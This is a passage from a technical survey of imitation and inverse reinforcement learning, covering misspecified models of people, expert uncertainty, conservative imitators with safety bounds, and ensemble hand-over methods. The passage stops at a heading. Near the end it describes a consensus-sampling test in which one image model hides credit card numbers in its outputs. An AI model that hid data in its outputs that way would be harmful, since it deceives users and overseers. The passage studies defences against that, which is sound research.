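The methods in the previous section already contain normative assumptions. For instance, Shah and colleagues started one version of their learned planner from optimal planning. Weaker assumptions are possible, but they reveal less about a person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning a task and assumes only that their average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero. In general, this reveals only the person's preferred action in each state, not how they rank the others. The stronger Boltzmann assumption allows guarantees about the whole reward function, but a person could meet it perfectly only by already knowing the value of every action.

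Strong assumptions can still be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16% to 24%. This worked partly because the assumption is roughly true there, since most people do try to take a good route home. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that chatbot policies trained on human preferences can be useful even though the data only partly determines the reward.

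Behavioural cloning avoids the problem altogether because it predicts actions without evaluating whether they were good. But since it never separates the operator's goal from the operator's mistakes, it will stop short whenever the view is poor, as in the table's third row.

### How wrong can the model of the person be?

A system that infers a person's goals must assume how that person plans, and the assumption will never be exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which departures from the three most common models of a person still leave the inferred reward acceptable. They assumed unlimited data, so that any error comes from the model, and judged the inferred reward by two tests. The weaker test requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stricter test requires it to rank all policies in the same order,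 which matters when the best policy is out of reach.

The optimality model assumes that people take only the best actions, so a system using it treats every observed action as one of the best. If the operator stops short once in a thousand attempts, the system rates stopping short as highly as a firm grasp.

Boltzmann rationality passes the weaker test much more easily. It passes exactly when, in every state, the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. An operator who grasps firmly in 40% of attempts, stops short in 35% and knocks the cup over in 25% meets this condition, whatever causes the errors. If firm grasps fall to 34% and short stops rise to 41%, the system infers the wrong goal.

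The Boltzmann model can pass the stricter test with a wrong value of β, but not with any other error. Suppose the operator grasps the cup firmly 60% of the time, knocks it over 25% of the time and stops short 15% of the time. The system correctly infers that a firm grasp is best, but it also infers that knocking the cup over is better than stopping short. A robot whose gripper could not close fully would then knock the cup over. The true β must also be the same in every state, so the system can make wrong inferences if the operator takes more care over some decisions than others.

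The maximum-entropy model assumes that people value some randomness in their own behaviour and plan ahead for it, which makes options more attractive when they keep many good choices open. On the stricter test, the model is robust only to a wrong weight on that randomness.

For example, an operator chooses between a shelf with one free space and a shelf with five equally good ones. The second shelf is better by 1 point, so a Boltzmann-rational operator with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time. A maximum-entropy system with a weight of 1 counts each space as a separate option, so it would predict 83% even if the shelves were equally good. Because the observed rate is lower, it wrongly infers that the first shelf is better by about 0.6 points.

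#### Slightly wrong discounting or physics

All three models fail even the weaker test if the system assumes the wrong discount factor or is wrong about how actions change the world. In 2023, Skalse and Abate required the best policies to match exactly and presumed that nearly correct assumptions would lead to a nearly correct reward, but their later work found no guarantee of this.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards at distance 0 rank all policies identically, those at distance 1 rank them in opposite orders, and unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. A small distance also limits how much a robot can lose by pursuing one reward in place of the other. They proved that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward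 is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one. The only exception is a world in which actions make no difference.

Suppose a person can carry a cup straight to the shelf or put it on a tray first. We can take any reward function, add 990 for reaching the tray, and subtract 1,000 for the next step, from tray to shelf. If the person's discount factor is 0.99, the later loss counts as 990, so the changes cancel and the person behaves as before. We therefore can't tell from recordings whether the reward includes these amounts. With a discount factor of 0.98, the loss counts as only 980, so the same changes make the detour 10 points more attractive. Larger amounts would increase this difference.

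A similar result holds for physics. Suppose that on a slippery grid, an attempt to move right is equally likely to end in a step straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these steps. Another gives −1 for the straight step and 2 for each diagonal one, so the average is also 1. If leftward moves slip in the same way and their rewards have the opposite sign, people on the slippery grid would behave identically under both functions. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, the first function favours moving right and the second favours moving left.

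This ambiguity weakens one of the main reasons for inferring rewards, which is to reuse them in new settings. Skalse and Abate's 2023 analysis shows that the inferred reward carries over safely to new starting positions. But with any of the standard models, it may lead to the wrong policy when the physics changes, such as when a robot arm moves differently from the operator's own, even if the model of the person was perfect. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work showing that data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

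Small errors in the predicted behaviour can also matter, because opposite rewards can produce almost the same behaviour. If a firm grasp is worth 0.01 more than stopping short, a Boltzmann-rational operator with β = 1 chooses it 50.25% of the time. If it is worth 0.01 less, the figure is 49.75%. Skalse and Abate proved that similar pairs exist among rewards of any fixed overall size, so excluding very small rewards doesn't solve the problem.

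#### More realistic models can be ambiguous too

People probably don't discount future rewards by a constant factor, so a natural remedy is to assume hyperbolic discounting, as Evans and colleagues did. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone who joins a gym planning to exercise but, once there, prefers to go home.

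They proved that behaviour generally isn't enough to identify the best policy for people who discount in this way, even with the right model and unlimited data. Evans and colleagues got plausible answers from short routes, but they had built in assumptions about which preferences and failings were likely.

A system can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys the flashier of two packages because they can't properly assess the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, such an error leads the robot towards the opposite of the true reward. Some of these errors do much less harm than others, so designers may be able to err towards the safer ones.

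#### How worrying are the worst cases?

Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness is strict, because a model fails it if even one pair of rewards causes trouble. The pair in the tray example contains huge amounts that happen to cancel, and few real goals look like that. Hong and colleagues also found that tiny biases could ruin an inference in theory, but under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that this bound assumes a single best-fitting reward and uses squared distance, which can be small even between opposite rewards. They also acknowledge that a model could fail their test and still lead to nearly the right reward in most cases.

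Knowing something about the reward in advance can remove the worst cases. If the operator is known to care about only one event, such as the cup moving from the gripper to the shelf, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policy is best. This holds only if the true reward fits that description, which can't be confirmed from the operator's behaviour.

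## What do an expert's doubt and caution tell the learner?

A recorded action shows what the expert chose but not how close the choice was. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) describes a group of people who are each 51% sure that a picture shows one thing and 49% sure that it shows another. If each can give only one answer, they all give the first, and the data makes them look unanimous and certain, even if more people like them are recruited.

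A learner that gives a guess the same weight as a confident choice can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose an operator has two possible grasps and their stated confidence is accurate. A choice made with 95% confidence favours that grasp by 19 to 1, while one made with 55% confidence favours it by only 1.2 to 1. It would therefore take fifteen independent guesses for one grasp to outweigh one confident choice of the other. A policy cloned from ten such guesses and one confident choice would use the guessed grasp 91% of the time, although the evidence favours the other.

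Estimating a person's expertise, as ILEED does, only partly solves this. The estimate describes how good the person usually is in a given situation, but the same operator can be sure of one grasp and guess at the next.

### Asking people how sure they are

Collins, Bhatt and Weller recruited 248 people online to sort small, blurry photographs into ten categories. Each person gave the most probable label and its probability, a second label if they wished, and any labels they thought were definitely wrong. People's first choice matched the accepted label about 84% of the time, and including their second choice raised this to 92%.

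Image classifiers trained on probabilities from about six people per photograph did about as well as classifiers trained on single answers from about 51 people. But giving probabilities took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a single answer. Six people therefore spent 192 seconds on each photograph, about twice as long as the 51 people combined. The method makes most sense when qualified people are scarce, as they often are in robotics. An operator could hardly type in probabilities while steering a robot arm, but might do so while watching a replay.

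A second study, *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023), tested models that identify features of an image, such as a bird's wing colour, before predicting its species. A person can correct a feature that the model gets wrong. These corrections helped much less when people gave a probability instead of a definite answer. Training the models on uncertain labels restored some of the benefit, but too much simulated uncertainty in training was harmful.

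Verbal confidence labels were hard to use. An older set of bird photographs came with the labels "Guessing", "Probably" and "Definitely", and the models' accuracy sometimes depended heavily on which number the researchers substituted for "Probably". The labels also didn't show which alternatives the person was considering. Someone who chose "Probably" for a beak's shape may have been certain that it wasn't round and undecided only between dagger-shaped and pointed.

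Collins and colleagues therefore asked 89 people for probabilities directly and collected 4,984 answers. Most people were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that features they rated 70% likely were present about 70% of the time, but a few were very poorly calibrated. Easy cases improved the overall figures, since almost everyone correctly gave rare colours such as purple a probability of zero. People tended to understate small probabilities and overstate large ones, often rounding them to 0 or 100%.

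A learner should probably correct for this tendency. Rounding 98% up to 100% turns odds of 49 to 1 into a certainty that no later evidence can outweigh, and the missing 2% might be the chance of hitting someone. Even the models trained on uncertain labels struggled with these real answers, and some corrections turned a right prediction into a wrong one. Collins and colleagues still argue for collecting people's doubts. If a bird's tail is hidden, even an expert can't know its shape, and forcing a definite answer may do more harm than poor calibration.

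### When demonstrations differ

People may also do different things in the same situation because they are in doubt, or because several actions would work. Sometimes an action seems unpredictable only because the learner has seen too few examples. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) uses entropy to separate the learner's own uncertainty from the variation in people's behaviour.

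Suppose the learner has several plausible models of the operator, and ω stands for whichever one is right. Then

H(a) = average of H(a | ω) + I(a; ω)

H(a) is the total uncertainty about the operator's next action. The average of H(a | ω) is the behavioural uncertainty, which would remain even if the correct model were known. The mutual information I(a; ω) is the model uncertainty, which measures how much the models' predictions differ.

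For example, one model predicts that the operator takes a cup by the handle 90% of the time and by the rim 10% of the time, and a second model predicts the reverse. If the two models are equally likely, the learner expects each grasp half the time, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits are model uncertainty. The learner then queries the operator twice, and the operator chooses the handle both times.

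| | Total | Behavioural | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| After one answer | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| After two answers | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

The answers show which model is right, but the operator will still use the rim one time in ten. A surprising answer can raise the model uncertainty for a while, though on average answers lower it. Because the operator's variation remains, a system that asks whenever the total uncertainty exceeds 0.4 bits would never stop asking.

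The same paper tested this with an agent that followed written directions through simulated buildings. One teacher always gave the same answer in a given place, and another picked at random among good answers. With the second teacher, an agent that asked whenever behavioural uncertainty was high did so on 39.0% of steps, up from 27.1%. Its success rate barely changed, from 29.6% to 29.8%. Model uncertainty would be a better trigger, but estimating it took a lot of computation. In a simpler task with two teachers who preferred different routes, an estimate that needed less computation rose during training when it should have fallen.

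In the paper's own method, the agent asks for help only when it predicts that it won't make enough progress alone. Its query rate rose only from 27.8% to 29.6%. However, the teachers have to report how far the agent is from its goal, which real people may misjudge.

Progress is useful here because entropy can't distinguish deliberate variety from guesswork. An operator who grasps a cup by the handle and by the rim equally often has 1 bit of behavioural uncertainty. So does an operator who reaches left or right at random because the camera doesn't show where the cup is. But both grasps lift the cup, while half of the guesses miss it.

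*DemoSpeedup* (2025) interprets variation more simply, treating parts of a demonstration with varied actions as needing less precision and speeding them up more. That is probably right for moving an empty gripper across a table, but it could be wrong where the actions varied because the operator was guessing. Hejna and colleagues found that the moment of grasping was hard to predict even in recordings by skilled operators, and a grasp needs precision.

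#### A robot arm that yields when unsure

Silvério, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Imitation Learning using Kernelized Movement Primitives*, made a robot arm respond physically to uncertainty. Their method predicts where the robot's hand should be, along with a variance. Near the demonstrations, the variance reflects how much they differed. Far from them, it approaches

σ²N/λ

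where σ² and λ are settings and N is the number of reference points taken from the demonstrations. In their experiment with a real arm, the settings were both 1 and N was 500, so the variance approached 500 however consistent the demonstrations had been.

The controller corrects departures from the predicted path more strongly when the variance is low, so the arm is stiff where the demonstrations agreed. Where they varied or there were none, the arm is compliant, meaning it gives way when pushed.

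The researchers demonstrated seven handovers of a paint roller and five painting strokes. During a handover, the robot's arm was soft at first because the demonstrations had started in different places, and it stiffened as it neared the person's hand. When the hand was far from both sets of demonstrations, the person could push the arm around freely.

Silvério and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly separate the two kinds of variance. One remedy they suggest is to choose settings that make the variance far from the data much larger than any real variation in movement. Compliance makes sense for either kind when the arm is beside a person, but less so when it is holding a full cup.

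### Care as a sign of danger

Inverse reinforcement learning has trouble judging how bad an outcome is when people always avoid it. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, a person would choose an action that is 20 points worse than the alternative about once in 485 million times, and one that is 1,000 points worse even less often. Ten thousand recordings would almost certainly contain neither choice, so the learner couldn't use them to tell whether the avoided outcome was a nuisance or a catastrophe.

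In *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, Hanslope and Aitchison (2023) propose using another signal, the extra care people take when a catastrophe is possible. In their experiment, a player moves around a grid that contains a cliff, choosing a direction and a level of carefulness c. The chosen move happens with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ, so each extra unit of care halves the chance of a slip. The penalty for taking care is proportional to c.

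Suppose each unit of care takes 1 point from the player's score, and every slip leads to a fall that takes D points. Raising the level of care, c, by one is then worthwhile as long as 2^(c + 1) is less than D. The best level is 3 if the player loses 10 points in a fall, 9 if the player loses 1,000, and 19 if the player loses a million. The level of care shows roughly how bad a fall would be, even though the player may move in the same direction in all three cases. If the player chooses 9, a fall must take between 512 and 1,024 points.

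In the experiment, standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning badly underestimated the penalty for falling, even with 10,000 attempts to learn from. With the carefulness signal, 100 attempts by a simulated player or 10 by a human were enough to recover the penalty's severity. The test was small, and the human player was one of the researchers. The player also entered the level of care as a number, whereas a robot would usually have to infer it from an operator's movements.

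People's decisions about risk can provide similar information. For example, suppose an operator stops the arm when the chance of a collision is 1% but lets it continue when the chance is 0.1%. To this operator, a collision must be between 100 and 1,000 times as bad as a stop. If every collision were either certain or impossible, the operator's choices would show only that a collision is worse than a stop. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proved that preferences are easier to identify when the decisions involve more uncertainty. In the collision example, the learner would also have to know how likely the operator thought a collision was.

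#### Estimating care from speed

People tend to slow down in narrow spaces. Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, use this to decide when a robot should hand control to a person. Their method predicts the average μ and standard deviation σ of human speed in each state, then calculates

risk = disagreement among trained policies / (μ + σ)

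If μ + σ beside a peg is a tenth of its value in open space, the same disagreement counts ten times as much beside the peg. The person takes over when the risk passes a threshold.

Four people used the method to teach a real robot arm to reach a shaft between obstacles and to thread a ring onto a peg with 2 millimetres of clearance. Every attempt during training succeeded, compared with about 40% when the robot considered only disagreement, and the robot handed over control slightly less often. After training, it succeeded in every test without help, while the disagreement-only method succeeded in 42.5% and 55.0% of tests on the two tasks.

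The conditions suited the method, because the participants had experience with robots and had practised until they succeeded repeatedly. Oh and Matsubara point out that someone in a hurry might move fast even where precision matters. *SAIL* (2025), a method for running robots faster than their demonstrators, relies less on the demonstrator's pace. It slows the robot wherever the path is complicated or the gripper opens or closes. But it could miss a danger beside a straight path, where a careful person would have slowed down.

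### Slowness has other causes

When people choose between two options, slowness usually means that they have only a weak preference. The drift-diffusion model describes such a choice as a running total of evidence that drifts towards the better option while random noise pushes it up and down. The person decides when the total reaches a boundary. If v is the difference in reward and the boundaries are at ½ and −½, then

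chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ)

average time = tanh(v/2) / (2v)

The first formula is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. The person chooses the better option more than 99.99% of the time whether v is 10 or 20, but raising v from 10 to 20 halves the average response time from 0.05 to 0.025 units. A learner can therefore use response time to infer the strength of a preference when the choices are almost always the same.

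*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a system that adapts to new people from their choices alone can't work for every possible reward, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. In experiments on choices between images, *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) found that adding response times clearly improved on using choices alone. Response times also take people no extra effort to provide, unlike confidence scores. However, *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that it is still hard to measure how well a system has learned the strength of a preference.

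An operator who hovers over a cup may be deciding between two equally good grasps, which suggests low stakes, or may be afraid of breaking the cup, which suggests high stakes. The operator may also be someone who always waits for more evidence, a habit the drift-diffusion model represents with wider boundaries. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) notes that the model has a separate parameter for time not spent deciding, such as the time it takes to press a button.

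Equipment and other people also affect speed. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove a remote robot more slowly as the connection delay grew, up to about 400 milliseconds. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) notes that people also use hesitation to negotiate who goes first or to soften a commitment.

Slowness can also come from habit or inexperience. In the Square recordings that Guo and colleagues studied, the less experienced operators took 1.74 times as long as the experienced ones to get from grasp to success on the same task. A learner that took their pace as a sign of danger would overestimate the risk. In the cliff calculation, a player who is always three units more careful than necessary makes a fall look eight times as bad as it is.

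Cloning raises a different problem, because it copies what a careful person does without the reason for it. *HABIT* (2026) describes a waste-sorting task in which operators at first paused the robot whenever a person approached. The trained policy often collided with the person. After the operators were told to move the robot back instead, the policy learned to keep clear. Pausing may well have been a reasonable precaution for the operators, but it gave the policy no example of moving out of the way.

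People also take no special care over dangers they don't know about. An operator who doesn't know that a cleaning fluid is flammable may carry it past a heater at full speed. A player who hasn't noticed the cliff might choose a carefulness of 1, and the learner would conclude that a fall loses the player between 2 and 4 points. Asking the player how confident they felt wouldn't correct this, because they would sincerely say they were sure.

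## Can an imitator be kept about as safe as its demonstrator?

A learner that can't tell how bad an outcome would be can still avoid actions that its demonstrator would not take. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues built an imitator on this idea and proved limits on how much it can raise the probability of a bad event. The imitator can't restart after a crash. It also has no separate training phase, because the demonstrator stays available and the imitator learns whenever it asks the demonstrator for the next action.

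### The lowest plausible probability

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model has a prior weight and gives every action a probability in every situation. These probabilities can depend on everything that has happened so far, so the models can represent a demonstrator whose habits change over time.

When the demonstrator supplies an action, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The imitator's own actions leave the weights unchanged because they provide no evidence about the demonstrator.

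The imitator then ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models, but the number kept never exceeds 1/α.

Finally, the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the demonstrator with the leftover probability, θ. As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action itself than the demonstrator would be.

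#### Two models and two grasps

Suppose an operator can take a cup by the handle or by the rim, and the imitator has two models with equal weights. Model A predicts that the operator will take the handle 90% of the time, and model B predicts 60%. With α = 0.05, the imitator keeps both models.

| | Handle | Rim | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | |
| Imitator acting alone | 60% | 10% | 30% |
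| Final result if A is right | 87% | 13% | |
| Final result if B is right | 78% | 22% | |

The last two rows include the operator's answers to queries. If A is right, the operator takes the rim in 10% of queries, which adds 3 percentage points to the 10% of grasps in which the imitator chooses the rim itself. The rim is then 1.3 times as likely as it would be with the operator in control. In general, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely. An imitator that averaged the two models would take the rim 25% of the time, 2.5 times as often as the operator.

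Each time the operator answers "handle", the odds in favour of A rise by a factor of 1.5. After eight such answers in a row, B's weight is 3.8%, which is below α, so the imitator drops B. It then follows A exactly and never asks again. Since only answers change the weights, B can't return. If B is right, eight "handle" answers in a row would still occur about 1.7% of the time, and the imitator would then make a permanent mistake that it can't detect.

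### The travel agent experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated version of the travel agent who varies her restaurant recommendations. She has three clients, and for each request she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each choice, each client wants a "yes" with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the agent.

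A client leaves if the recommendations make some other set of preferences more than 100 times as likely as the client's real preferences. A client who always wants a Michelin star leaves the first time a recommendation lacks one.

With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made about 487 queries on average in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Only about 12,300 of those steps involved a request, and the imitator was set up in advance to do nothing in the rest. The agent therefore still handled roughly 4% of the requests.

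One run shows how cautious the rule is. After 1,000 steps, the most probable model gave one recommendation a 22% chance, while another model gave it 11%. The second model had only about one four-millionth of the leading model's weight, but it was still in the set, so the imitator used 11%.

The experiment favored the method because the true model was on the list. The recommendations also did not affect which request came next, so an early mistake could not lead the imitator into unfamiliar situations. Losing no clients in twenty runs is also consistent with a true chance of up to about 14% of losing a client in each run.

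### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem shows that the sum of the cubed query probabilities over the imitator's whole lifetime has a finite expected value. Queries therefore become rarer, though they may never stop completely. The cube arises because the imitator sees its models' errors only when it queries, so it gets less evidence as it queries less.

A second theorem shows that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. With two equally weighted models and α = 0.05, this probability is at least 90%.

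The other theorems assume that this has happened. In that case, the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. The difference between the resulting histories may keep growing, but the average difference per step shrinks to zero. There may be events that only the demonstrator would cause, but none that only the imitator would.

The last theorem limits how likely an event can be under the imitator. For any fixed number of steps, the less likely the event is under the demonstrator, the lower the limit. This holds for every event at once, so nobody has to list the bad ones in advance. Unlike the earlier bounds on cloning, the theorem doesn't assume that the harm from a single mistake has a maximum. Cohen and colleagues argue that such a maximum is unrealistic, since people may keep an event extremely rare precisely because it would be extremely bad.

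These last results on whole histories also require the demonstrator and the environment to respond the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions. An operator who stops paying attention because the robot does most of the work would violate this condition.

### The safety bound in numbers

Let p be the probability of a bad event within t steps if the demonstrator always acts. Let P be its probability under the imitator, counting only the cases in which the true model stays in the set. The proof of the last theorem shows that

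p ≥ P × exp(−(t²s/P)^(1/3)), where s = |A| × (24/w + 12)/α³

and |A| is the number of actions. For the two grasps, |A| is 2, w is 0.5 and α is 0.05, so

s = 2 × (48 + 12) × 8,000 = 960,000

The inequality is useful only if it rules out P = 1, where the event is certain. For a single step with P = 1, the exponent is minus the cube root of 960,000, or −98.65. The bound therefore falls below 1 only if p is below e^−98.65, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴³. The published theorem solves the inequality approximately for P and has almost the same threshold, roughly 10⁻⁴³.

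No real event has a probability that low and still matters. For 100 steps, the threshold falls to about 10⁻⁹²³.

The bound also doesn't cover cases where the imitator drops the true model, which could happen up to 10% of the time here. Reducing that limit to one in a million requires an α of 0.0000005. For a single step, the threshold for p would then have more than four million zeros after the decimal point.

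The imitator is much safer than this bound suggests. In the two-grasp example, the chance of taking the rim rose only from 10% to 13%. Since θ can't exceed 1, no action can become more than twice as likely in one step, so a 1% risk becomes at most 2%. Doubling at every step gives a limit of 2ᵗ × p over t steps. In this example, even that crude limit has a less demanding threshold than the theorem does for the first 2.9 million steps.

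The theorem is so loose because it has to cover every possible event, including the rare event that querying lasts far longer than expected. In the experiment with the travel agent, the theorem on querying limits the sum of the cubed probabilities only to about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all 531,441 models start with equal weights. Even an imitator that asked at all 32,768 steps would satisfy this bound, but the actual imitator asked about 487 times.

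The experiment shows that the rule can work well on a small problem when given the right list of models, but not how often it would fail elsewhere. The theorems apply far more widely, but their numerical guarantees are too weak to certify a real system.

The guarantee is much stronger for events the demonstrator would never cause. If the true model stays in the set and gives an action zero probability, the imitator also gives it zero probability. For example, if the agent never sends a client to a restaurant without a star, the imitator won't either. The guarantee is weak for things the demonstrator does rarely.

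### Human errors pass through

A person's probability of doing something harmful is rarely zero. An operator might swing the robot's arm into the shelf once in every thousand cups they move. The true model of this operator includes these collisions, so an imitator that converges to the operator will also hit the shelf about once in every thousand cups. If the operator moves 200 cups a day and the robot moves 2,000, collisions go from one every five days to two a day, even though the imitator is as safe per cup as the operator.

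The imitator copies systematic errors, such as always stopping two centimetres short, even more reliably, because the models soon agree on them. Querying the operator more would not help, since the operator would give the same answer and may make other mistakes when asked.

An imitator that always takes the most probable action can remove random slips, as the chess models did, but it loses the guarantee. If an operator carries a cup past someone's head 60% of the time, this imitator would do it every time. The conservative imitator would choose that route on its own at most 60% of the time, provided the true model was in the set, but it would not learn to avoid it.

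### What the guarantee needs

The most demanding assumption is realizability, which requires the demonstrator's true policy to be on the list of models. If it is missing, the models may all make the same error, and disagreement among them won't reveal it. For example, suppose an operator slows down whenever a cup contains hot liquid, but every model on the list ignores the cup's contents. The models may all agree on moving fast, in which case the imitator will carry hot coffee at full speed without asking.

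Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the realizability assumption is often unrealistic, because no computational model will match a person exactly. They suggest that an approximately correct model may be enough if it also makes the bad events unlikely, but they do not prove this.

A longer list makes realizability more plausible. One option is to include every program that runs in linear time (time proportional to the length of its input) and give shorter programs more weight. But each model then gets a tiny share of the prior weight. If the shortest program that describes the operator is 1,000 bits long, its prior weight is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. α has to be smaller still, so the limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities exceeds 10¹²⁰⁰.

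Recording the demonstrator for a while before the imitator starts to act can help. If half of the models by weight confidently predict one action and the other half another, a single observation nearly doubles the true model's weight. In the worst case, though, each observation rules out only one more model, and the true model's weight hardly rises.

Someone also has to choose α. Cohen and colleagues recommend a value a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight, but they have no general method for estimating that weight, which nobody knows. If α is too large, the imitator may drop the true model. If it is too small, the imitator keeps asking for help because of models that are almost certainly wrong.

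With linear-time programs, a computer could in principle calculate the imitator's actions, but the calculation would take far too long. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose anchoring a reinforcement learner to this imitator, but they call the imitator intractable. They had no practical version to test, and they leave how to approximate it as an open question.

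### Neural networks that hand over control

Practical systems use a few neural networks instead of the weighted list and hand control to the expert when the networks' predictions differ too much. These methods came before the conservative imitator and have no comparable guarantee.

*DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) generates the different predictions from one network by using dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units each time it runs. The novice, the policy in training, acts only if a large enough share of its predicted actions are close to the expert's action. In one test, at least 60% had to be within a distance of 0.3.

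That test used HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. The other versions of DAgger in the comparison lowered the combined reward of novice and expert, but letting the novice act under this rule did not. This also held when noise made the novice's observations less accurate than the expert's. In a second test, a simulated car had to leave a room using noisy distance measurements, and the novice trained with DropoutDAgger also learned best. But the method has three settings to tune, and strict settings made it learn no better than plain cloning.

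In *EnsembleDAgger*, the same researchers (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) replaced dropout with several separately trained networks. The novice acts only if its average action is close to the expert's (the discrepancy rule) and the variance among the networks' actions is small (the doubt rule).

In a simulated pendulum test with ten networks, the doubt rule let the novice act mainly near states the expert had already labelled. The discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered, often dangerous places where it matched the expert by chance. On HalfCheetah, with five networks, the doubt rule trained better novices for the same loss of combined reward. Using both rules was always more cautious than using either alone.

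These experiments are limited as evidence about safety with people because the experts were computer programs and supplied an action at every step for the rules to compare with the novice's. A person can rarely do that for long. The doubt rule can work without the comparison, which makes it the closest of these rules to the conservative imitator.

However, the doubt rule treats unfamiliar states as dangerous and familiar ones as safe. Menda and colleagues point out that this fails where an expert often has to pass close to danger, as when threading a ring onto a peg. The networks' doubt would be low there because they had been trained on many examples, even though a small error would have serious consequences.

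They also assume that the expert has one main action in each state. If an operator sometimes grasps the handle and sometimes the rim, networks trained with squared error may all predict the same useless grasp in between, so the doubt rule would let the robot try it. The conservative imitator avoids this problem because its models assign a separate probability to each grasp.

#### When to interrupt the expert

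The conservative imitator can query the demonstrator for a single action at any moment, which would be awkward for someone using a joystick. LazyDAgger, which Cohen and colleagues review, hands control to the person when its estimated error rises above a threshold and takes it back only when the estimate falls below a lower one. The person answers more queries in total but is interrupted less often.

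In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025), the learner finishes each attempt without interruption, then asks the expert to label the states that its existing data covered poorly. This is convenient in a simulator, but the labels come too late to prevent a crash.

### Minimum rules for large models

The conservative rule requires taking the minimum over every possible action, which is easy when there are only two grasps to consider but impossible when the actions are all the paragraphs a language model might write. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, found a way to apply parts of the rule without listing the possibilities.

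In the simplest version, the algorithm picks one of the models at random and draws an output from it. It accepts that output with probability

lowest probability from any model / average probability from all models

and otherwise abstains. With models A and B from earlier, the draw is the handle 75% of the time, and the algorithm accepts it with probability 60/75. It draws the rim 25% of the time and accepts it with probability 10/25. The results are 60% handle, 10% rim and 30% abstention, exactly as under the conservative imitator's rule, with abstention in place of a query.

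The full algorithm can average the s lowest probabilities instead of using only the lowest, and can make up to R attempts before it abstains. Kalai and colleagues proved that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. It is enough for some of the models to rarely produce unsafe outputs, even if nobody knows which ones and none of them matches a demonstrator. This partly relaxes the realizability assumption, but the guarantee covers only one output at a time, and risk can accumulate over repeated use.

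The drawback is frequent abstention. If two of three models are safe and their outputs overlap by 20%, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9ᴿ. Getting that limit below 10% takes 22 attempts, which also multiplies the limit on risk by 22. Abstention is more likely with long outputs, because even safe models may word the same answer differently. If a system applied the minimum rule word by word and had a 5% chance of stopping at each word, it would finish a 200-word answer about once in 28,500 tries.

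In a small test, Kalai and colleagues used three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would release such a picture a third of the time. The algorithm released none across 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. The hidden messages were easy to catch because the bad source gave its own picture a probability of 1 and the ordinary sources were very unlikely to produce it. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by excluding models it identifies as unsafe for a particular task. An imitator that did the same would have to avoid excluding its only accurate model of the demonstrator.

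#### Do the models disagree enough?

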